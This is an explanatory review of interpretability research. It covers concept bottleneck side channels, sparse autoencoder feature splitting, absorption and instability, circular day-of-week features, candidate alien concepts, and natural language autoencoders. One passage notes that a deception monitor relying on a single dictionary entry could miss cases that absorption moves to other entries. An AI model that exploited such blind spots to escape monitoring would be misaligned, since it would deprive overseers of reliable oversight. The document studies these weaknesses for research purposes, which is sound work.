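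Residual designs keep unlabelled information separate from the concepts. One version computes a score from the concepts with a readable rule, such as a weighted sum, and adds a single correction computed from the raw input. Another passes the concepts and an unlabelled vector through another network, which makes it harder to follow how they combine. Havasi and colleagues' side-channel bottleneck learns extra yes-or-no values, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the bird dataset. When part of the concept list was removed, it matched the accuracy of the leaky soft model.

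Users can switch off the side channel. A small network then estimates typical hidden values from the listed concepts, and the model averages its answer over those estimates. With the channel off, Havasi and colleagues' model did about as well as a hard bottleneck built without one. The difference in accuracy between having the channel on and off therefore shows how much accuracy came from unlabelled information.

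### How much of the answer is unlabelled

Accuracy alone doesn't show how heavily a model relies on its free channel. Two proposed measures assess this reliance in different ways. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as the information the listed concepts give about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together. Debot and Marra's sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs on which the answer stays the same when the free channel is cut off from the input.

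The 50 birds and 50 planes show how much completeness and independence scores can differ. The list contains only "bird" and "plane", the task is to find the birds on water, and a free channel supplies the missing fact, so the model gets all 100 photographs right. The answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty and the listed concepts remove 0.31, so completeness is 38%. Without the free channel, the model can do no better than answer "no" every time. That changes its answer on only the 25 birds on water, so the independence score is 75%. But a model that ignored the concepts and put everything through the free channel would also score 75%, because most of the correct answers are "no". An independence score therefore means little without knowing what a constant answer would score.

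The score also has a larger margin of error than Debot and Marra suggest. They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases, but the inequality they cite guarantees only about 56% to 64%.

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy use their free channels heavily, even when the listed concepts are enough for the task. They therefore added a penalty on the difference between the model's answers with and without the free channel. In a model with a linear final layer that classified photographs of celebrities' faces, the penalty shifted many of the largest weights for predicting "young" from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, so much of the model's reliance on unlabelled values had been unnecessary.

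A model can rely heavily on a free channel even when no concept is missing from the list. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two listed concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express this rule, so a model with a linear final layer has to put the combination in its free channel. Debot and Marra saw the same effect when models had to add two handwritten digits. The digits were on the concept list, but the linear models could be accurate only by relying on unlabelled values. A more flexible final layer would reduce that reliance but make the step from concepts to answer harder for people to read.

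### Keeping the free channel from repeating the list

A free channel can also make the listed concepts irrelevant. If it contains its own copy of "has wings", the final layer can use that copy, and then correcting the labelled value does not change the prediction. When Espinosa Zarlenga used ordinary joint training on a model with 500 free units, its accuracy did not rise as he supplied more of the correct concept values.

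Some remedies penalise overlap between the listed concepts and a free channel, an unlabelled vector that supplies the details the list leaves out. Ismail and colleagues used this approach for image generators in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, and later in language models for protein design. The penalty pushes the free channel towards a right angle with the concept representations. A person can then change a listed property and generate a new image or protein. The language model Steerling-8B also combines listed concepts with a free channel.

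A free unit can still carry information about a listed concept when the two are at right angles or have zero correlation. Suppose a free unit is 0 for half of the inputs, −1 for a quarter and 1 for a quarter, and a listed concept is present exactly when the unit is 0. Their correlation is zero, but the unit's value always shows whether the concept is present. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same problem in concept whitening, which removes correlations between axes. After whitening a digit classifier, they could still predict each of three concepts from any of the axes they examined, including those assigned to other concepts.

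*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a stricter penalty, based on information instead of correlation, for whatever a concept's representation contains beyond the concept itself. This addresses leakage inside the labelled part of the model, but it requires estimating information, which is difficult for large vectors.

Even if the free channel contains no information about the listed concepts, it may still determine most of the answer. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish removing the overlap between the free channel and the listed concepts from reducing the model's reliance on the free channel. They also argue that removing the overlap can badly hurt designs with simple final layers, because these need the free channel to hold combinations of listed concepts.

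Espinosa Zarlenga instead leaves the contents of the free channel alone and adds a loss for wrong answers when all the listed concepts have their true values. During this part of training, the labelled value of "has wings" is always at least as reliable as a copy in the free channel, so training favours a final layer that uses the labelled value. With a strong weight on this loss, the model with 500 free units became highly responsive to corrections, and this version reached 73.3% accuracy.

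He then compared its final layer with that of the independently trained bottleneck by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds and 2.0 for a hybrid model without the extra loss. This is good evidence that the two models use the listed concepts in similar ways, but weak evidence about how much the model relies on the free units overall, since 500 of them can have a large combined effect even if none has a top-five weight.

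Responsiveness to corrections has the same limitation. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no concept loss became responsive to corrections after training with the extra loss. A correction test shows that the listed values affect the answer in the right way, but other information may affect it just as much.

### Losing the information, hiding it or leaving it unexplained

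If a closed concept list is incomplete and each value is hard and reflects only the concept it names, the model loses whatever the list omits. If the values are soft and the final layer learns from them, the model may keep the omitted information but encode it in values labelled as other concepts. A free channel keeps that information in a clearly unlabelled part of the model, but nobody can say what it means.

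Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should accept some leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and a partial explanation is more useful when the model it explains is accurate. He calls leakage "benign" when it supplies information the list omits and stays separate from the part of each concept that a user corrects.

A strict bottleneck with hard values still has an advantage, because the listed concepts fully explain the model's answer, even if they can't explain why the correct answer is different. A hospital that has to justify each decision might reasonably accept lower accuracy for that explanation. The explanation can still mislead, because an omitted concept can distort the weights on the listed ones, as in the speed and stamina example.

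The better argument for a free channel is that its use can be measured and limited. A designer can penalize the model during training for relying on the channel, then report how much accuracy the unlabelled values add and how often they change the answer. A user can also run the model on a single X-ray with and without the channel. If the two grades agree, the listed concepts are enough to produce that grade. If they differ, the grade depends on something unnamed, and the user can ask a radiologist to look again.

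An average cannot replace this check on individual cases. A free channel that changes only 2% of grades could be responsible for every diagnosis of a rare condition, or it could be responding to a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the hidden values and adding the interpretable ones to the concept list. They accept that some may not be interpretable, and no measure of reliance can identify those in advance.

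## Splits and merges found in trained networks

Most neural networks learn without a list of concepts, so researchers have to find out which features they contain, using a tool such as a search through single neurons or a sparse autoencoder. If those features don't match human categories, the network may divide the world differently from people, or the tool may have introduced the mismatch.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

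Researchers first looked for features in individual neurons, and some were easy to understand. In 2020, for example, Olah and colleagues found that line features in an image classifier combine into curve detectors (cited in Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). But many other neurons, including some in language models, were polysemantic, like the unit in Freiesleben's example that responds to cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how polysemantic neurons ended the early hope that single neurons would be the basic units of explanation.

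The problem is easy to reproduce. For *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs took random neurons from three openly available language models, listed the words that each neuron promotes most, and found no clear pattern. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and Guide Labs sells an alternative, but the result fits what others have found.

A polysemantic neuron may not be a merge that the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

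Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo these apparent merges. Their dictionary entries need not correspond to individual neurons, and are often much easier to label than neurons are.

Some entries cover several items on a concept list, and whether they count as merges depends on the list. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, learned one concept for "you" across six languages. This is a merge if the list has a separate item for each language, but an exact match if the list includes "second-person pronoun". The example is only indirect evidence about ordinary networks, because Guide Labs trained the model on about 33,000 labelled concepts and designed it to keep concepts apart. The model also learned about 100,000 concepts without labels, including the one for "you".

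### One entry becomes several

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, and a larger dictionary often splits one entry of a smaller one into several. They call this feature splitting. The best-known case comes from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who studied a small language model. One of their dictionaries had a single entry for base64, a code for writing files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger dictionary had three entries in its place. One fired on the letters in base64 text, another on the digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

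Few people would have put these three categories on a concept list. Most people who have heard of base64 think of it as one thing, and they would usually have to decode a string like "SGVsbG8" (which encodes "Hello") to tell whether it contains text or part of a photograph. But each category has a short description that a programmer can understand at once, so their absence shows that the usual lists are incomplete, not that the categories are beyond human understanding.

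Other splits follow more familiar distinctions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They found one entry that fires on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on words beginning with a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, they tried to predict a word's first letter from the single best entry, then from the best two, and so on. If an extra entry improved the prediction by more than a set amount, they counted a split. They found more splits in sparser dictionaries, which use fewer entries for each input.

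Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of different sizes to the same network. "Base64" matches one entry in the smaller dictionary and splits into three in the larger one, so a count of splits means little without the dictionary's size.

### Why "short" stops starting with S

A split is fairly harmless, because someone can find all the parts and add them up. Absorption is harder to notice, because a general entry seems to match a category but does not activate in some cases that a more specific entry covers.

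Chanin and colleagues used first letters in their tests because the right answer is always clear. In one dictionary of about 16,000 entries, they found an entry that fires on words starting with S. It detected these words well but imperfectly, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. In a sample prompt, it fired on most of the S words but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A different entry, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead.

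To find where the missing information had gone, they compared both entries with a linear probe they had trained on labelled words to detect a first letter of S. The "short" entry had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the general entry's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the general entry would have.

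They then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Switching off the "short" entry damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other entry. After they removed the S direction from the "short" entry, switching off the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting "starts with S" from an entry that anyone would label "short".

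This happens because of the sparse autoencoder's training loss. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. A dictionary with an entry for each direction can reconstruct the activation by activating both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" entry then has to stay off for "short", or the S direction would be counted twice.

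This works only because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the entry for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was active. With the lengths used above, absorption reduces the average penalty from these two features from 0.30 to about 0.27.

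Human categories are full of such hierarchies, as with robins, birds and animals, so absorption could affect almost any general concept. Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by Google DeepMind and some they trained themselves on two other models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts a case only when the general entry is completely off and one specific entry clearly dominates.

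No dictionary entry detected first letters as well as the probe did. The category was in the activations in a form that a linear readout could find, but the dictionary divided it among its entries, so the mismatch in absorption comes from the dictionary.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Splitting would be less of a problem if it stopped at some point. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness and indivisibility with eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

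A test of completeness moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the activations. Entries that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. The second-smallest dictionary had 657 of these among its 1,536 entries. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose 0.59 above its usual level, while the error of the dictionary that had the entry rose 0.29.

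Adding entries that did resemble existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Some of these entries resembled several in the smaller dictionary at once, which doesn't fit the idea that larger dictionaries only split entries. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which fire for a blue square. With nine entries, it can have one for each combination, and only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry version, so a larger dictionary may have no entry for "blue" even though the network represents colour separately from shape.

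To look for such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in a dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that fired for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, though, because the other four entries were chosen at random. The parts also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

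Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete set of indivisible features, at least in the two models they studied. They recommend that researchers choose the size that suits their task, and they leave open whether another method could find such a set.

### The same dictionary, trained again

If a sparse autoencoder recovers features that are really there, training it again from different random weights should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two autoencoders from different random weights on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 entries. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted an entry as shared if its similarity to its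 partner was at least 0.7 on both of two measures. Only 42% were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on the larger Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine dictionaries trained from different random starts, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the entry matched to it in a second dictionary was almost unrelated. A single dictionary will probably leave out some features that people can understand.

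This result could mean that the second dictionary missed a feature altogether, or that it described the same part of the activations with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of entries were stable and 10% were unstable.

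Removing a set of unstable entries harmed the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries also fired less often, and their descriptions tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable entries' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'.

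Although the individual entries didn't reappear, together they covered much the same directions in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 unrelated directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while entries for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so 20 features in a plane can be described in many ways that fit about equally well. The earlier example of discs had the same ambiguity, since size and brightness could be mixed without changing the images.

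This is good evidence that instability can come from the choice of directions, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The unstable entries in GPT-2 were spread over an effective 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, which is enough space for many different features. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that some unstable entries may have other causes.

The type of sparse autoencoder makes a large difference to the results. The table gives some of these results for the same layer and number of entries. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and the ReLU version penalises the sum of all activations.

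| Type | Entries active per input | Variation explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The tools in the last two rows explain the same share of the variation, but TopK has three times as many unstable entries. Both were applied to the same network, so the difference must come from the tools. More training doesn't remove the instability either, since the unstable share in the main setting levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

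### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no categories, so it is a useful control. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They labelled and scored a sample of the dictionary entries with a version of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

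These high scores may simply reflect the text. A random network still turns each word into a fairly distinctive pattern, so a dictionary can contain an entry that fires on "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that entry correctly. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each entry fires on. In trained networks, but not in random ones, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

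Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-2 and found that stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one. With random weights, the share of stable entries collapsed, although the entries could still get high description scores. If a well-described feature also appears in a random network, it is evidence about language, not about what the network has learned.

### A week in two dimensions

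Engels and colleagues argue that some features need more than one dimension, whereas sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if it can be rotated into two parts that are either independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be roughly independent, while features for different dog breeds are rarely active together. If no such rotation exists, the feature is irreducible and has to be studied as a whole.

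They searched for such features by grouping dictionary entries with similar directions and looking at what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group placed the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Researchers tested whether models use the circle that represents the days of the week in their activations. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, while random guessing among the days would get about 7. They then moved an activation's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the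 other day. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 right despite having the circle, so finding a shape in the activations doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

An ordinary dictionary breaks up such a circle. Two entries could describe any point in the plane if they were allowed negative values, but both would usually have to be active, and the sparsity penalty favours having more entries and using fewer at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for curved features in general, a dictionary can either capture the whole shape with a small group of entries or tile it with entries that each cover a small part. Some apparent splits may therefore be tiles of one continuous feature.

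Tiling is especially misleading for the days of the week. Seven entries, one for each day, would match human categories perfectly, with both conditional entropies at zero, but would leave out the order of the days. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, a perfect match between entries and numbers also hid the arrangement that the network uses to add.

There is little evidence that the gaps between the days on the circle represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in October 2026, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but these were at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

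They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They took another direction, off the circle, from the difference between early and late times. A change of the same size in that direction moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

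The space between the days didn't seem to represent anything else either. When a prompt could have referred to either of two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In 32,799 excerpts from the web, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shifts that the surrounding text causes for all days alike. When they moved an early layer's activations around the circle, the later layers changed in steps, with little change near each day and much more in between.

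The week therefore looks more like seven separate states in a circular order than a continuous ring. This weakens the claim about continuous time but not the claim that the feature needs two dimensions, since the days are still in circular order. Gupta and colleagues note that days are themselves discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also cite a 2026 result that a model can represent a repeating concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations, so whether a model uses a circle has to be tested in each case.

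### The network's categories or the tool's

A sparse autoencoder can't find a distinction that is absent from the activations. If it has separate entries for the letters and digits of base64, the activations for the two must differ in some way. But where the autoencoder divides the activations, and how finely, depends on its size, sparsity rule and random initialization as well as on the network.

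Retraining with a new random start takes little compute and can catch some of the tool's artifacts, but an entry that reappears may still be misleading. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it should tend to recur from one start to the next. For example, a "starts with S" entry could appear in every run and miss "short" each time. Catching this requires comparing the entry with a probe trained on labels, which is possible only when people already have the category.

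Interventions come closest to testing the network itself. If changing a feature changes the model's answers in the expected way, and an equally large change in another direction does not, the network probably uses the feature. Without the off-circle direction for comparison, Gupta and colleagues could not have ruled out that their change was too small to affect the predicted hour.

By these tests, absorption and much of the disagreement between dictionaries come from the tool, while the circular order of the days comes from the network. Feature splitting is harder to attribute to either one. The finer distinctions are present in the activations, but showing that a network treats base64 letters and digits as two categories would require changing one without the other and seeing a difference in the network's behavior.

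A feature that passes every test may still be one that people don't understand. Pierucci and colleagues treat a feature's geometric shape, its recurrence in other networks and its accessibility to people as separate matters.

### What happens to "one feature per concept"

Some concept-mapping objectives assume that each concept should have one feature, but a concept loss with a readout from the whole layer does not need to. It can add up the entries for "l" and "L", or collect the S direction from "short" and every other word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues' probe is a readout of this kind, which is why it outperformed each individual entry.

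Labelling pipelines give each entry its own description, and absorption makes such a description wrong in cases that nobody has checked. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses where a missed case is serious. A monitor that watches one entry labelled "deception" could miss deception about money, for example, because a more specific entry fires instead. The examples that activate the general entry would all look right, because the failure is in the examples that don't. To find such failures, a pipeline would have to search for cases of the category that the entry misses, as well as check the description against the entry's own activations.

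Methods such as concept whitening build a separate axis for each concept into the network. Seven axes at right angles can represent the seven days, but every day is then equally far from every other, so the layout doesn't place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the seven labels omit nothing that lies between the days, but they still omit the order, which the models in Engels and colleagues' experiments appear to use when they count forward from Monday. A training objective could preserve the order by giving the week a two-dimensional target instead of seven labels, but its designer would have to know about the circular arrangement beforehand.

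## Features in trained networks that have no human name

Researchers did not expect separate dictionary entries for letters and digits in base64, but a programmer can describe both in a few words. A feature for which nobody has found a human category would be a bigger obstacle if a model's behaviour depended on it. Researchers have found many features without names, but none is yet a clear case of a feature that a model relies on and people cannot understand.

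### Alien concepts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start, like Been Kim, with one set of concepts for the machine and another for people. People can come to understand some of the machine's extra concepts through effort, a translation or a good explanation. The others, which are the most extreme kind of mismatch, are "alien concepts" that affect the model's computation but can't effectively be translated into human terms.

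Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In the strong form of the conjecture, people could understand everything important about a network's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as external memory and good explanations. In the weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for either form. They point out that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes, could hardly proceed if most of a model's concepts were alien. That is a good reason to find out whether the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

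The conjecture is also hard to test. The strong form applies only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. If the class contained only minds that people can understand, the conjecture would be true by definition. The weak form needs a measure of "most", and the paper's suggestion, the share of variance explained, may be a poor guide to what matters. The definition treats a concept that people can't translate as one they can't understand. But people can learn some concepts from examples alone, and researchers have tried to teach grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero this way.

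### How to recognise a candidate

Most interpretability methods start from a human concept, so they are unlikely to find one that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues argue that these methods mostly find human concepts because researchers designed them to, and that their success therefore reveals little about what else a network contains. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge the features it finds by whether someone can label them afterwards.

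In Pierucci and colleagues' own approach, which leaves naming until last, a candidate has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available labelling methods describe it poorly or inconsistently, although the feature itself stays stable.

One recommended way to show that a feature affects behaviour is to compare its effect with that of random directions of matched size, then repeat the test on new data. Without these checks, a search through many features and many possible effects is likely to turn up something striking by chance.

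A feature can meet all three conditions and still turn out to match a familiar human concept. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the examples that most strongly activated one direction looked unrelated. That direction would have been an excellent candidate for a feature with no human name until someone recognized it as the cosine at frequency 42.

An unexplained feature may just be one that nobody has studied properly, or it may be noise or an artefact of the tool that found it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that researchers may later find an ordinary interpretation even for a feature with a clear causal role.

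A hypothetical feature with no human equivalent could fire on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more precise relation that people don't have a concept for.

Not knowing what a feature means also makes it harder to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern can also misrepresent that property. For example, copying the pattern for "bird" into the activations for a photograph of a plane should make the model more likely to treat the plane as a bird. With an unnamed feature, researchers can copy the pattern and see what changes, but they can't tell whether the model has made a mistake.

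### Image patterns that people overlook

The best-known early candidates for features with no human name came from image classifiers. Changing a photograph of a dog too slightly for people to notice can make a network classify it as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes can contain real evidence for "cat" that people don't use.

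To test whether a network can learn from features that people don't notice, researchers made tiny changes to photographs so that a network would misclassify them. They labelled each photograph with the wrong class and trained a new network on these photographs and labels. In one version, the wrong label was always the next class on the list, so a network that learned from what people can see would give wrong answers on ordinary photographs. The new network still classified about 44% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. It could only have learned to do this from the tiny changes.

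Other researchers disputed how much this explains. Preetum Nakkiran created adversarial changes that fooled one network but were useless for training a new network to recognize the classes, so some adversarial changes exploit only one network's quirks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns people cannot see were much less useful to networks trained without labels, such as by filling in hidden parts of images, while the features people can see remained useful. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general properties of images.

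The original experiment is still good evidence that a network can rely on predictive patterns that people overlook. But it showed the combined effect of many patterns without isolating any one of them, so nobody could try to describe one or teach it to people. Failing to notice a faint texture is also very different from being unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the experiment only as an example of concepts that aren't obvious to humans, which is a much weaker claim than saying those concepts are alien.

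### Unlabelled features in protein and genome models

Models of proteins and DNA seem more likely to contain unfamiliar concepts, because they learn from sequences that people did not write. ESM-2, for example, learns to predict missing amino acids in proteins. For *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 and compared their entries with biologists' annotations in a protein database, such as the locations of binding sites. In the layer with the most matches, about 2,500 of roughly 10,000 entries matched a known concept. The other three quarters do not necessarily represent features unknown to biology.

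Some mismatches between features and annotations came from omissions in the database. One feature fired on a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes, but also on a protein whose record did not mention the pattern. Another database showed that the protein contained it. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe features that matched no annotation, and some of these descriptions predicted well where the features would fire.

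*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on DNA. One of the model's features fires both on viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome and on short segments of the bacterium's own immune system. This is another odd combination that background knowledge can explain, because bacteria copy those segments from viruses so that they can recognise the viruses later.

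Researchers follow up features that look promising, so these cases are not a random sample. Many other features remain unexamined, and some may well represent things biologists don't know yet. But if biologists worked out what such a feature detects, it would become a new human concept and would not be alien.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a language model's activations perfectly, and the part they miss might also contain unknown features. That part affects the model's behaviour. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

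The missing part of the activation, called the error, is partly predictable. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, and that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error. Some of this predictable error probably comes from ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn, like the "make sure" entry missing from Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary. Another part of the error persisted as dictionaries grew, but it showed fewer signs of undiscovered features.

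A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error can include features too rare to get their own dictionary entry, curved features that a sparse sum approximates badly, and mistakes made by the autoencoder, so not all of it is evidence of alien concepts. To find a candidate alien concept in this error, researchers would first have to isolate something that recurs and show that it affects the model.

Low scores from automatic labelling are even weaker evidence that a feature has no human name. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score. But many neurons are polysemantic, so a short description can fail even when every feature the neuron helps represent has an obvious name.

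### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A different approach is to ask how much of an activation words can capture. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

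FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. This usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on reconstruction alone raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions contain some information that the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention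 worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

A good reconstruction doesn't require a good explanation, so the 60% to 80% figure doesn't show that words can express that much of what the model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor reads a fixed prompt containing the description, then returns the resulting state of a layer. A description could therefore lead to roughly the right activation by resembling the original text, without explaining what the activation represents.

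A verbalizer can easily score well on reconstruction by quoting the text instead of describing a feature. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version in which the verbalizer receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens and no description scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so most of the reconstruction score was available without describing any feature. The paper doesn't treat the copying as a major problem at present, because the system still did well on other evaluations.

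Descriptions can support reconstruction even when they are false. Researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B began training with deliberately implausible summaries, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. The system was nearly as accurate as usual at reconstruction, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. When training began with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible statements still fell from 21% to 7.6%.

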